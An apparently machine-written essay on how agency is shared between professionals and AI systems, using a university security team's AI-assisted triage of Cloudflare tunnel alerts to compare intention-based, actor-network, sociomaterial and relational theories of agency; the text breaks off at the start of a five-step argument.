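# Shared agency between people and AI systems in professional decision-making

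## What agency means when an AI system takes part in a decision

Agency is the capacity to act and make a difference. In professional work, people have usually attributed it to a person, such as the radiologist who reads a scan or the caseworker who grants or refuses a benefit. Many of these professionals now work with AI systems that score cases, write drafts or carry out part of an investigation. Scholars disagree about who acts when such a system has influenced the result. Some attribute agency to the person alone. Others attribute it to the person and the system together, which they call shared agency. Still others say it depends on whom other people hold accountable.

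### An alert about a tunnel

A routine decision at a large university shows where they differ. The university's security team receives an alert that a device on its network has connected to a Cloudflare tunnel. Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company, and its tunnels make a machine inside a private network reachable from outside. Encryption hides the traffic, but the destination's name is readable as the connection opens, so monitoring equipment can match it against the tunnels' usual naming pattern. The tunnels have innocent uses, but intruders can also use them to send commands to a machine they have taken over. One alert of this type includes a warning about BlueAlpha, a hacking group known to do this. An AI system checks the team's records and several outside databases, then drafts a report with the verdict "uncertain". The analyst closes the alert as harmless because students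 run their own devices and often set up tunnels.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 alerts of this kind that went the same way during a field study of the team. The deciding factor was a base rate, a sense of how often such tunnels turn out to be innocent. The analysts knew it from working there, but it was not in any database the AI system could access. So who decided that the tunnel was harmless?

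The team is a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's networks for signs of intrusion and responds to them. Detection software compares network activity with a library of rules and raises an alert at each match. Most alerts are harmless, but somebody has to check. Deciding whether an alert is harmless, uncertain or a real attack is called alert triage. For the tunnel, the analyst must find out which device had a given network address at a given minute, who registered that device, and whether any outside service has reported the destination as malicious. The answers are in separate systems, and each query depends on the result of the one before. The analyst then writes a report with a verdict on what the alert is and a recommendation on what to do about it, and either closes the ticket or escalates it.

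Expert judgement is a trained person's decision on a case that rules and data do not settle. In the tunnel alert, a rule had matched but the lookups were inconclusive, so the analyst decided using knowledge of the university. Such judgement can still be wrong. A base rate for tunnels at the university does not establish who set up this one, and an intruder who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to choose something that students often do. Banstola and colleagues did not have other analysts redo the tickets, so their study cannot show that all fifteen tunnels were innocent.

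Experts also have to justify their judgements in writing. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on the automatic assessment of SOC reports, contains a sample critique of a report that dismissed an alert as a false positive. The report gave general assurances that the traffic served business purposes but never explained how the odd patterns in it fitted any legitimate use. By that standard, a report that offers "students do this" as a justification would also have to connect this particular tunnel with a student's device.

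### Agency as intention

Philosophers have mostly explained agency through intention. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Both philosophers held that one event can have several descriptions, and that it counts as an action if the agent intended it under at least one of them. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar may have meant only to turn on the light, but they also alerted the burglar. Suppose one of the fifteen tunnels belonged to an intruder. The analyst meant to close a harmless alert, but leaving the intruder connected was also the analyst's action, whatever the AI system had put in its draft.

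This conception usually comes with a causal theory, which holds that an action is intentional when the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. "In the right way" excludes accidents, such as when an analyst's intention to close a ticket makes them so nervous that their finger slips onto the button.

*Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (Bandura, 2007) builds a fuller account of human agency on the same foundation, defining an agent as someone who intentionally influences their own functioning and circumstances. Agents form intentions, anticipate likely outcomes, hold their conduct to personal standards, and examine whether their own thinking is sound. People can also exercise proxy agency, by influencing someone who has the means they lack to get what they want, or collective agency, by pooling their efforts. An AI system resembles a proxy in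 that it fetches what the analyst would otherwise have to fetch, but Bandura had other people in mind, and whether software can take their place is disputed.

On the intention account, the AI system acted only if it has something that can properly be called a belief or intention. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states where doing so helps to predict behaviour. An analyst who expects the system to query the device register "because it wants to find the owner" may well predict correctly, and would then have some ground for treating the system as a modest sort of agent. Most defenders of the standard theory also require real internal states with the right content. Davidson thought that only humans had such states, because he thought they required linguistic competence. His criterion is harder to apply now that software writes fluent reports, though fluent output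 may fall well short of the competence he meant. Philosophers have not settled the question. *AI Agents*, a call for papers from the journal *Inquiry* with a deadline in May 2026, invited work on whether language models can make choices, form intentions or act for reasons.

Michael Bratman's planning theory sets a different standard. According to Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, it requires an autonomous agent to choose its own goals as well as plan for them, and it is the theory that researchers on multi-agent software most commonly accept. The AI system in the SOC planned a sequence of lookups but did not choose its goal, which came with the ticket.

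On the intention account, the analyst made the decision about the tunnel, and the AI system was one of the causes of what the analyst believed. Critics find the account too demanding, since some simple organisms seem to act without having beliefs. Its defenders can reply that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. A bigger problem for work with AI is that the account explains little about the lookups and the draft, which take up most of the time spent on a ticket.

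### Agency as an effect

Bruno Latour and other proponents of actor-network theory, a school in the sociology of science, do not require an actor to have intentions. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle summarise Latour's position as the view that an actor is anything that makes a difference, and that finding out which things do takes investigation. Latour argued that if only intentional humans could act, it would be hard to see how a door closer or a list could. On this view, agency is an effect of people and things acting together, an idea that several theories of work with technology have developed in detail.

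On this account, the analyst, the AI system, the detection rule and the records together produced the decision about the tunnel. We can test this by removing parts one at a time. Without the detection rule, there would be no alert and nothing to decide. Without the analyst's knowledge of student habits, the verdict would stay at "uncertain". Without the AI system, the analyst would do the lookups by hand and quite possibly close the ticket the same way, later in the afternoon. The AI system may therefore have made a large difference to the report and none to the verdict, and saying only that both it and the analyst "acted" would hide that.

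The main weakness of a causal definition of agency is its breadth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that agency in the widest causal sense is virtually everywhere, because any two things that interact change each other. A political objection, which Timaite and Castelle take from the sociologist Monica Casper, is that crediting things with agency can draw attention away from the people who hold power over those things and should answer for them.

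### Agency as a status

Another group of sociologists and anthropologists treats agency as a status that people grant. Fabian Anicker and colleagues, whose theory Timaite and Castelle adopt, study when people begin to treat something as an agent that can answer for its actions, which they call the social licensing of agency. They set aside the question of what agency "really" is. In the tunnel case, they would say that the analyst decided, because the SOC treats the analyst as the person to ask for the reasons.

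On this view, whether an AI system counts as an agent depends on the setting. In a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff, cited by Timaite and Castelle, some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. A SOC where everyone says "the AI cleared it", and nobody thinks to question the analyst, would be treating the AI as the agent instead of the analyst. An intention theorist would say that this SOC is mistaken about who decided. A status theorist would reply that there is no further fact for the SOC to be mistaken about, so the two theories conflict here.

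The status and intention accounts thus agree on the tunnel partly by luck. If an analyst closes the ticket without reading the draft, the SOC will still hold that analyst responsible, so the analyst is still the agent on the status account. On the intention account, the analyst is the agent only for closing the ticket, which was intentional, because the analyst formed no judgement about the tunnel.

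Disciplines do not share a common definition of agency. Swarup lists competing theories from sociology, philosophy and computer science and wants to merge several of them into one that could measure how much agency a person gains or loses. Timaite and Castelle think this project is misconceived. They follow the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who holds that agency is not a quantity and that it is not useful to talk about having more or less of it. People who claim that AI reduces human agency share Swarup's assumption that agency can increase or decrease, often without realizing it. Their claim is easier to examine if human agency is defined as people's ability to form their own aims and judgements and to affect outcomes accordingly.

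### Autonomy, control, authority and accountability

Writers on AI often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, though autonomy has been defined no more consistently than agency. Timaite and Castelle collected definitions of autonomy from the 1990s. In one, Pattie Maes called a software agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to turn what it senses into action. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig expected an autonomous agent to succeed in a wide variety of environments, given time to adapt. Cristiano Castelfranchi held that autonomy among several agents is inherently a social notion.

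For AI systems at work, autonomy is better defined more narrowly, as how far a system carries work forward without a person directing or approving each step. After the analyst enters a ticket number, the AI system in the SOC chooses each lookup itself until it has enough information for a report. It has a good deal of autonomy over the investigation but none over closing the ticket, which only the analyst can do.

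Control is the ability to determine what happens. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, Timaite and Castelle group control with two other abilities, designing one's behaviour to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. The analyst can rerun an investigation, rewrite the standing instructions that set the order of the lookups, or ignore the draft. The AI system can call only a fixed set of functions that read data and change nothing.

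Authority is the right to decide, and corresponds roughly to what Enfield and Kockelman call entitlement. A person can have control without authority, or the reverse. A technician may be able to disable any account on the network but have no right to. An analyst with a hundred tickets waiting has the right to judge each of them but little real ability to do so.

Accountability means being the person who can be asked to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Timaite and Castelle call it answerability and distinguish it from responsibility, which often implies personal morality. They compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed and built. The person has less control in each successive case, and it becomes harder to say who answers for an accident. Banstola and colleagues write that in the SOC, the analyst closes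 the ticket and answers for it, even when the AI system supplied false information.

### Three kinds of AI in a decision

An AI system's part in a decision depends on what it produces. Analytic AI takes the data on a case and returns a category, a ranking or a score, such as the probability that an alert is malicious or that a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour. The person making the decision receives the score at a definite point and weighs it with everything else. Somebody must also choose the threshold above which people act on a score. That person may be a manager or an engineer not working on the case, but they make part of the decision in advance.

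Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. It typically contributes a draft to a decision, so the person reads a finished account of the case, with reasons and a conclusion, before writing their own. Checking a draft differs from weighing a score because a made-up sentence reads just like one based on a record, and the reader has to go back to the source to tell them apart.

Agentic AI connects a model of this kind to tools and lets it work over many steps. The SOC's system follows a common design called ReAct, in which a language model alternates between writing out what it still needs and calling a tool to get it. Such a system influences the decision early, because its choice of lookups determines much of the evidence the person will see. The label "agentic" describes software with some autonomy, but it doesn't establish whether the software has agency in any of the senses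 above. Timaite and Castelle object to the label because they expect companies to use it to shift blame onto their products.

An agentic system can also take part at a late stage of a decision, if its owners let it carry out the verdict as well as draft it. The university's builders prevented this by giving their system read-only tools, so a verdict of "uncertain" could stay in a draft until an analyst dealt with it. If the system had been allowed to act, it would have needed a rule for whether to leave the tunnel open, block it, or call a person in uncertain cases. Whoever wrote that rule would have decided, before the first alert came in, how to handle all fifteen tunnels.

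## Sociomaterial accounts of people and technologies acting together

Sociomaterial accounts hold that people and technologies produce action together in practice, so nobody can explain what a security team does by studying only its people. For example, someone who writes a rule for handling uncertain alerts still affects decisions after going home, because the rule is still running. These accounts come from the sociology of science and from information systems research, where they are now common. Schultze, van den Heuvel and Niemimaa (2020), in *Enacting Accountability in IS Research after the Sociomaterial Turn(ing)*, counted 219 information systems journal articles between 2009 and 2019 that used the word "sociomaterial" or a variant of it. Sociomaterial theorists disagree about whether people and technologies are separate things before they meet at work.

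### Actor-network theory

Actor-network theory is the oldest of these accounts, and most of the others borrow from it. One of its founding studies, *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), followed three marine researchers who wanted to restock the scallops in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany, which heavy fishing was depleting. In Japan, the researchers had seen growers hang collectors in the sea, fine-netted bags in which scallop larvae could attach themselves and grow out of reach of starfish. Nobody knew whether the French species would attach itself to anything.

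Callon wanted to explain how three people came to speak for a whole bay, scallops included. He calls the process translation and divides it into four overlapping "moments":

- **Problematisation.** The researchers defined what everyone else wanted. The fishermen wanted a long-term living, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive. All of them, the researchers argued, first needed an answer to the question of how larvae anchor. Callon calls such a question an obligatory passage point.
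- **Interessement.** The researchers cut the others off from competing ties. A collector does this physically, by separating the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges. Meetings and graphs of the falling stock did it for the fishermen's representatives.
- **Enrolment.** The parties settled terms. The researchers moved the collectors and tried different materials until more larvae attached. Their colleagues accepted the numbers on condition that the researchers credit earlier work.
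- **Mobilisation.** A few stood in for many. About a hundred larvae became a count and then a curve on paper, which persuaded a meeting in Brest in November 1974.

The alliance then broke down. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve fishermen dredged up the protected young scallops, despite what their representatives had agreed. Callon calls both events dissidence, because the few scallops and fishermen taken as representative of the rest turned out not to be.

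He uses the same words for larvae and fishermen, a rule he calls generalised symmetry. Under two related rules, the observer takes no side in the actors' disputes, whether about nature or society, and does not sort events into "natural" and "social" beforehand.

We can apply Callon's question about spokesmen to the university's tunnel alert. A connection became a line in a log, the line became the result of a lookup, and the result became a sentence in the AI system's draft. Each step made the event easier to present to the analyst but could also lose information. The draft's verdict of "uncertain" represented the databases fairly well, but not the students, whose habits no database recorded.

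In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour turned this way of working into a general programme. He thinks society is what sociologists need to explain, though they usually use it as the explanation, for instance by saying that an analyst closed a ticket because of the team's culture. He wants them to trace the ties that hold such a culture together, many of which are not social. In the SOC, these ties would include the ticket queue, the report form and the permissions on each account.

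Latour's test for an actor is whether it makes a difference to what others do, so a thing can be an actor if it permits, encourages, suggests or blocks an action without determining it. A report form with three boxes for the verdict makes "probably a student" hard to record, though it does not cause anyone to tick "uncertain". Latour (1999) objected to the hyphen in "actor-network theory" because it reminds sociologists of their old argument over whether individuals or structures come first. He blamed the hyphen for most misunderstandings of the theory.

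### Resistance, accommodation and where the line falls

Callon's account barely covers how people discover what a thing will do. Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist of science, made this the central subject of *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). Researchers try to get a machine to do something and fail, which he calls resistance. They respond by changing the machine, their own way of working or the goal itself, which he calls accommodation. Then they try again, and nobody can predict where the next resistance will come from.

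Pickering's best-known example is the bubble chamber, a detector in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles in a heated liquid. Donald Glaser invented it hoping to study cosmic rays on a small scale. He could not get cosmic rays to trigger the chamber in time, so he took it to particle accelerators, where physicists know when the particles will arrive. This resistance changed what sort of physicist he became. Pickering still keeps one difference between people and things, that only people act towards a future they have in mind.

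An analyst whose AI system returns "uncertain" for one tunnel after another has met a resistance in this sense. One accommodation is to rewrite the system's instructions. Another is to start reading "uncertain" as "probably a student", which leaves the software unchanged but changes what the word means to the team.

In the 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how much of a situation a machine has access to. She filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system, which inferred what they were trying to do and displayed the next instruction. The system could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as pressing a button, so it missed the conversation in which users explained to each other what had gone wrong. The users took each new instruction as a response to what they had just done, sometimes mistakenly.

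Suchman returned to this study in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) and argued that designers configure people and machines together. The design of a help system assumes a certain kind of user and divides what the user must supply from what the machine will supply. She wants researchers to study how people make that division and who gets to make it. She also insists that people and machines can shape each other without being equal or alike. The SOC's AI system has similarly limited access, since it can query the team's records but not the analysts' memory. That division could change if someone wrote down the analysts' base rates, because the system could then query them.

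### Entanglement

Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher, uses the term "intra-action" for a relation that gives things their boundaries and properties. It replaces "interaction", which implies that the things exist before they affect each other. The idea comes from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. Light behaves as a wave in one experimental set-up and as a particle in another, and for Bohr it makes no sense to ask which it is apart from any set-up. Barad generalises this to people and objects, and calls the point at which a practice separates one thing from another an "agential cut". On this account, agency happens in a practice and does not belong to any person or thing.

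Schultze and colleagues explain the difference with an example from Brent Slife. Someone who is freezing to death finds a pile of wooden tennis rackets and burns them. Most of us would say that the person is burning tennis rackets. On Slife's "strong" relational view, the rackets are firewood in this situation, and only someone who abstracts from the situation can call them sports equipment. A sceptic will object that the rackets burn because they are made of wood, which was true before anyone needed a fire.

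Wanda Orlikowski and Susan Scott brought Barad's idea into the study of work. They use the term "entanglement" for the claim that the social and the material do not exist as separate things before they meet in practice. In one study, they compared formal hotel inspections by the AA, a British motoring association, with traveller reviews on TripAdvisor. They argued that each arrangement of people, criteria and software produces its own version of a hotel's quality, rather than measuring a quality the hotel already has, and that hotel owners then run their businesses to suit that version.

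In Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski (2025), *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski*, Orlikowski recalls that she used to treat people and materials as interacting but separate. In the early 2000s she studied virtual worlds and found that her theories no longer worked on them. Barad, Suchman and the philosopher Annemarie Mol gave her a way to treat people and materials as inseparable.

Orlikowski did her best-known fieldwork before that change of mind. In the 1990s she studied the use of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages, at two companies. The IT department of a large consulting firm installed thousands of copies, but the consultants hardly used them. At a company she calls Zeta, customer support staff gradually rebuilt their work around the same program over two years. This is good evidence that software alone does not determine its effects, but it doesn't support entanglement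 in particular, because Orlikowski explained it at the time with structuration theory, Anthony Giddens's view that social structures exist only because people keep reproducing them in what they do.

### Imbrication

Paul Leonardi, who also studies technology in organisations, accepts that people and technologies produce action together, but he keeps them distinct. He calls the way they combine imbrication, after the overlapping tiles on a Roman roof. The tiles keep the rain out only together, but each remains separate, and the position of one limits where the next can go. Leonardi defines human agency as the ability to form and pursue goals, and material agency as what a technology does without anyone intervening at that moment. A technology has no goals, so people decide how to respond to what it does.

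In *When Flexible Routines Meet Flexible Technologies*, Leonardi (2011) asks how employees who cannot reach their goals decide whether to change their routine or their technology. His case is a computer simulation used to design cars. The engineers changed the technology when they saw it as a constraint that stopped them from doing what they wanted, and changed their routine when they saw the technology as an affordance that let them do something new. Each change then became part of the conditions for the next.

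The steps below illustrate how such a sequence might go in the SOC, although the first two resemble what any team does when it brings in this kind of assistant.

1. Analysts look up every address by hand in several separate systems. They see the systems as a constraint, because the queue grows faster than they can work through it. The team changes the technology and builds an AI system that does the lookups.
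2. The AI system now produces a draft before anyone has looked at the ticket. Analysts see an opening and change their routine. They read the draft first and search only where it seems thin.
3. The drafts keep calling student tunnels "uncertain". Analysts who read drafts first find this a nuisance, which it could not have been when they did their own searches. They change the technology again and add a line about students to its standing instructions.
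4. The drafts now call most tunnels harmless. Analysts see another opening and start closing tunnel tickets in batches.

At the fourth step, an intruder's tunnel could go unnoticed in a batch. No single person or program would have decided to stop checking tunnels. The practice would have come from a series of choices that each made sense given the one before. The order matters because without the second step there would have been no pressure for the third.

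Whether a technology is a constraint or an opportunity depends on how a person sees it. Leonardi (2009), in *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, argues that people form their view of a new technology both by talking to others and by using its features, and that the two can lead to different conclusions. An analyst may hear from a manager that the AI system saves time but repeatedly find, while handling tickets, that it doesn't.

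The rule about constraints and openings rests mainly on one case, and the title of the 2011 paper indicates that both the routine and the technology must be flexible. SOC analysts can rewrite standing instructions, but they probably cannot retrain the underlying language model. When they see a constraint they cannot remove, they have to change their routine instead or put up with the constraint.

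### Two readings of the tunnel alert

Entanglement and imbrication lead a researcher to watch different things. A researcher who starts from entanglement would sit beside the analyst for a single ticket. Before the detection rule matched, there was a connection from a device but no "alert" and no "suspicious host". The rule, the naming pattern of the tunnels and the warning about the BlueAlpha hackers made the device suspicious. The analyst's remark about students turned it back into a student's laptop. The researcher would record each of these changes, and would look for the moment when someone separated "what the AI found" from "what the analyst decided". That might not happen until the analyst typed the closing note. (Sociologists who treat agency as a status that people grant are interested in that moment too.)

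A researcher who starts from imbrication would need months of tickets. They would collect each version of the standing instructions, note when the analysts' routine changed, and ask the analysts what they had found frustrating or promising just before each change. Leonardi's rule predicts that complaints about the AI system will come before edits to its instructions, and that remarks about new possibilities will come before changes in how people work. If analysts complained for months but never edited the instructions, although they were free to, that would count against the rule.

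It is harder to say what would count against entanglement. Its defenders would answer that entanglement is a claim about what exists, and that observation tests the descriptions it leads to. Those descriptions can be useful, since a researcher counting edits to the instructions could easily miss that the word "uncertain" had changed its meaning.

### Does symmetry hide intention and power?

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, sociologists of science, attacked Callon's treatment of the scallops in their 1992 essay "Epistemological Chicken". Callon reports that the larvae stopped anchoring. If he knows this from the marine researchers, he has adopted the scientists' account of nature after promising to take no sides. If he claims to know it independently, he needs to be a better marine biologist than they are. Collins and Yearley thought that sociologists who adopted symmetry gave up their special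 skill in understanding people, who can explain what they meant, and got nothing in return.

A language model complicates their argument a little because it will produce an explanation when an analyst asks. But the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its draft. To find out what the AI system did, a researcher still needs its logs and probably an engineer's help.

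Callon and Latour replied that they had never claimed scallops have intentions. Symmetry is a rule for the observer, who should not assume in advance that humans act and things are only acted upon. Callon had already acknowledged in 1986 that countless vocabularies were possible and that his own was no more valid than the others. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the vocabulary less interesting, because if "negotiating with the scallops" is one optional way of talking, we learn nothing about scallops from it.

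The shared vocabulary also blurs a difference in responsibility that matters at work. Callon calls both the fishermen and the larvae dissidents. On Christmas Eve the fishermen broke an agreement made in their name, but the larvae had agreed to nothing and so had no agreement to break. An analyst and an AI system that skip the same required check leave the same gap in the report, but only the analyst can be asked for a reason and ought to have known better. These objections do not affect Latour's simpler claim, that things make a difference and that we should find out which ones do, because it does not need a word like "dissident".

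Critics also worry that talk of things acting distracts from the people who control them. This objection, raised in the previous section, applies to Callon too. Callon would say that power was his subject from the start, since translation is meant to explain how a few people get to speak for many. The scallop study explains this well. A similar study of a SOC might show how a vendor's default settings became the team's policy without anyone choosing it. But under Callon's rules the observer may not take sides, so we would also need a theory of accountability to decide whether the vendor should answer for the result.

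### Can anyone study what cannot be separated?

A different objection, to entanglement, comes mostly from critical realists. They hold that a world independent of us causes the events we observe, and that we can only infer its structure from those events. Alistair Mutch published their best-known critique in 2013. Carrigan (2016), in *theorising socio-materiality*, picks out two of his complaints: writers on sociomateriality promise attention to technology but neglect how particular systems work, and they cannot deal with the wider context of a practice. Mutch wants the social and the material "held apart for the purpose of exploring their interplay". He draws on the sociologist Margaret Archer, who argued that a researcher who merges two things can no longer ask how one affects the other.

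*Questioning the ontology of sociomateriality* makes a similar case against Orlikowski, arguing that if the material is always already social, the material side of a technology cannot be perceived on its own. The tunnel alert supports this objection. Because encryption hides the traffic, the rule matches on a tunnel's name, and its matches are often ambiguous. Encryption worked that way before the university had a SOC. An account of the alert that cannot state this fact separately from the analysts' practices leaves out much of the explanation. The objection also matters in practice, because a team that wants better decisions has to know whether to fix the rule, the instructions or the training.

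In *Sociomateriality*, their reply to Mutch, Scott and Orlikowski accused him of "critique by proxy" and of trying to exclude new perspectives from the field. They defended a tradition of plurality and the freedom to experiment. That is a good argument for letting people study entanglement, but it does not show how to study it.

Barad's agential cut offers a better answer. People at work separate the social from the material all the time, for instance when investigators blame "human error" or "a software fault", and researchers can study how they do it. Researchers also draw such lines themselves, and Schultze and colleagues argue that they should be accountable for where they draw them. On this reply, inseparability allows distinctions as long as no one treats them as having existed all along. A realist will say that some did, such as the distinction between an encrypted message and an unencrypted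 one.

An experiment with bots shows that the two sides can be close in practice. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Some played against a human and some against a bot, and the experimenters told some the truth about their opponent and misled others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing against a bot. The bot's effectiveness therefore seems not to have been a property of the bot alone, as a defender of entanglement could point out. But the experimenters learned this by separately varying who people played against and who they believed they were playing against,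 as Mutch recommends.

Another study that Yasseri and colleagues discuss is harder to reconcile with the view that the human part is fixed. Pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely, some with automatic help in braking or steering. The experimenters continued observing after they switched the help off, and found effects on how people gave way to each other that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. Imbrication can accommodate these effects because each tile affects the next, whereas a simple division of the work into human and machine shares cannot.

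A realist can also agree that agency is shared. In *Material Parts in Social Structures*, Elder-Vass argues that people and objects can together form "socio-technical entities" with causal powers that their parts lack. A security operations center (SOC) with its analysts, rules and software can watch a whole university network, which none of them could do alone. We can still describe each part separately and ask what it contributes. A realist can therefore explain clearly what it means for the team and its AI system to act together, without claiming that the two are inseparable.

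Not everyone would call such a view sociomaterial. Schultze and colleagues use "socio-materiality", with a hyphen, for imbrication and critical realism, and "sociomateriality" for Barad and actor-network theory. *Critical realism as a sociomaterial stream of research* argues that critical realism does not belong to the stream because it violates the stream's basic notions. The choice of method matters more than the label. The realists and Leonardi offer a more usable method for finding out how a decision about an alert was made, and a re-study of three banks likewise treats human and algorithmic agency as separate. The fifteen tunnels can be explained without the stronger claim that analyst and software had no separate existence.

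### AI systems in the making

AI systems are difficult for all of these accounts because much of what the systems do is hidden from view. In her interview with Shove and Baeriswyl, Orlikowski says that digital technologies have become harder for researchers to observe, and she expects machine learning and language models to continue the problem. She is also frustrated by studies that treat digital technologies as fixed entities. Scott and Orlikowski's 2025 article on AI in the making takes up this concern, and Yasseri and colleagues cite it for challenging the separation of technologies from the practices through which people develop and use them. In the SOC, the AI system's instructions change after the analysts receive it, and the underlying model may change too, so one of the tiles in Leonardi's account can change shape after it has been laid.

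For *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who select and test automation at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The airport wants autonomous ground operations by 2050, and its projects include passenger boarding bridges and self-driving wheelchairs. The interviewees tended to aim for full automation and leave questions about workers until later. Learning between workers and machines rarely continued after the pilot phase. Planners therefore settle much of what ground staff will be able to do before the staff use the equipment. The study did not interview ground staff, so it shows what the planners intended, not how the work turned out.

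Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues say they start from entanglement and reject approaches that treat the social and the material as separate. Yet they then describe automation technology and human actions as two separate things that shape each other. It is hard to see how they could have advised the airport without separating them. Orlikowski admits to a similar difficulty with the word "user", which implies a person separate from a tool. She dislikes the word but has not found a replacement.

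An editorial, *Beyond the tool view of AI*, suggests another reason why the language of tools fits AI badly. AI systems produce claims about what is likely, optimal or true from patterns in data, whereas a professional would draw on experience and training. The draft that describes a tunnel as "uncertain" makes such a claim, and an analyst can dispute it, which is not possible with a hammer. This may be less new than it sounds, since the car engineers in Leonardi's study also worked with a program that gave them information about the world.

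Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, extends actor-network theory to language models. She examines the network around a model, whereas most philosophers who ask whether it has agency look for a property inside it, such as intention. Because people often think of language models as immaterial, she distinguishes several ways in which they are material. They have material conditions of production, take concrete form in our devices, and affect our bodies. On her account, the network extends beyond the individual user to include human workers, technology companies and the natural environment. She does not claim that all of these act in the same way, and she calls for attention to how their agencies differ.

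Her argument is conceptual, so it cannot show how much any of these participants affected a particular decision. A network that includes everything from data centres to the analyst's wrists is too large to explain one closed ticket. The removal test from the tunnel alert helps narrow it by asking which connections would have changed the verdict if removed. Some distant connections might change it. If the university rents its model from a supplier, an update could turn "uncertain" into "harmless" in every tunnel draft overnight, and a researcher watching only the analysts would think they had become less careful.

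## Relational accounts: agency as something people grant and answer for

Relational accounts hold that agency arises in relations between actors and doesn't belong to any one of them alone. Sociomaterial theorists would mostly agree, but relational accounts come from sociologists and anthropologists who are more interested in how people treat each other, including how they assign praise, blame, rights and duties. Some accounts explain how one person's agency depends on other people. Others address how people come to treat something as an agent at all, a question that any team with a new AI system has to settle for itself.

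### Agency among other people

In "What Is Agency?" (1998), the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische describe agency as a process in time that combines habit, imagination, and judgement. People draw on earlier ways of acting, imagine possible futures, and judge how to fit both to the present situation. Every action involves all three, though one usually dominates. An analyst handling a tunnel alert relies on habit for the order of the lookups, imagination to anticipate what an intruder might do overnight, and judgement to decide whether to close the ticket now.

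Emirbayer and Mische think agency is always directed towards something, so the same person may act inventively in one setting and by rote in another. When an AI system does the lookups, it takes over work the analyst had come to do by habit. The analyst may then think harder about what else the alert could mean, or form a new habit of accepting the draft. The theory describes both outcomes well but does not predict which will happen.

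Ian Burkitt's "Relational Agency" (2016) makes other people more central to agency. He criticises Margaret Archer, the sociologist whose work Mutch used to argue against entanglement, for picturing individuals who stand back and reflect on the social structures around them. For Burkitt, people are "interactants" who depend on each other, reflect only some of the time, and have abilities they can use only in joint action. For example, an analyst cannot escalate an alert unless somebody can receive it. Because Burkitt bases agency on people's emotional relations with each other, it is hard to see how an AI system could take part.

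In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) discuss automation in therapy and use "co-agency" for responsible action that people and machines produce jointly. They attribute both intended and determined forms of action to people and machines alike. Defenders of the standard theory of action would ask what a machine's intended action consists of. Several sociologists have tried to avoid that dispute by studying when people treat a machine as if it had intentions.

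### Treating something as an agent

Monica Casper's political objection to crediting things with agency came from her research on medicine. In a 1994 article she asked what makes a fetus an agent. Surgeons who operate on a fetus in the womb treat it as a patient, while researchers who work with fetal tissue treat it as material. Casper argued that people make these classifications and that doing so affects others. If a surgical team treats the fetus as a patient with interests of its own, the pregnant woman's standing changes too.

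Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2016. Timaite and Castelle quote their proposal to treat agency and autonomy as "effects of discourses and material practices", which either join humans and machines or separate them. On this view, an army that calls a drone "autonomous" separates it from the people who chose its targets, wrote its software and keep it in the air. In *The age of machine autonomy*, Bächle (2023) describes the same choice between seeing autonomy as an essence and seeing it as a quality that exists only within a framework of symbols and materials.

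People can still set standards for machines. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for a United Nations meeting on such weapons, Suchman (2016) used "autonomy" to mean self-directed action. She made awareness of the situation a condition of lawful autonomy, because the laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. The condition applies to a soldier, a machine or a combination of the two, so a lawyer could use it without first deciding which is the agent.

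Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, offer the most explicit theory of attribution. They argue that people keep monitoring the social licence after granting it. In their theory, agents differ from non-agents in the abilities others attribute to them and in their relative power in social networks. In a SOC, a system may rank high on one and low on the other. Analysts may think highly of an AI system's lookups but give it no authority over tickets. They may also have a low opinion of an old script that can cut a professor off from the network by automatically blocking addresses.

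Anicker and colleagues add that not every entity can grant agency. An analyst can decide to rely on the AI system's drafts, but probably only the head of the SOC can let the system close tickets. This is more useful than saying that "people" grant agency, because it gives researchers a reason to find out who had the standing to do so.

Some researchers look for attribution in much smaller events. Due (2023), in *Assemmethodology?*, comments on a set of close studies of people with robots, smart speakers and self-driving shuttle buses. In one of them, Korbut argues that talking to a "conversational agent" counts as conversation if the human treats it as a participant. Due thinks agency emerges in a situation and that researchers should not assign it beforehand. He would apply the method even to two machines taking turns with no human present. Anicker and colleagues' account is unlikely to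 cover this case unless machines can grant each other a social licence.

### The argument that agency is not a quantity

Timaite and Castelle use the attribution theory to criticise how AI researchers and companies talk. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

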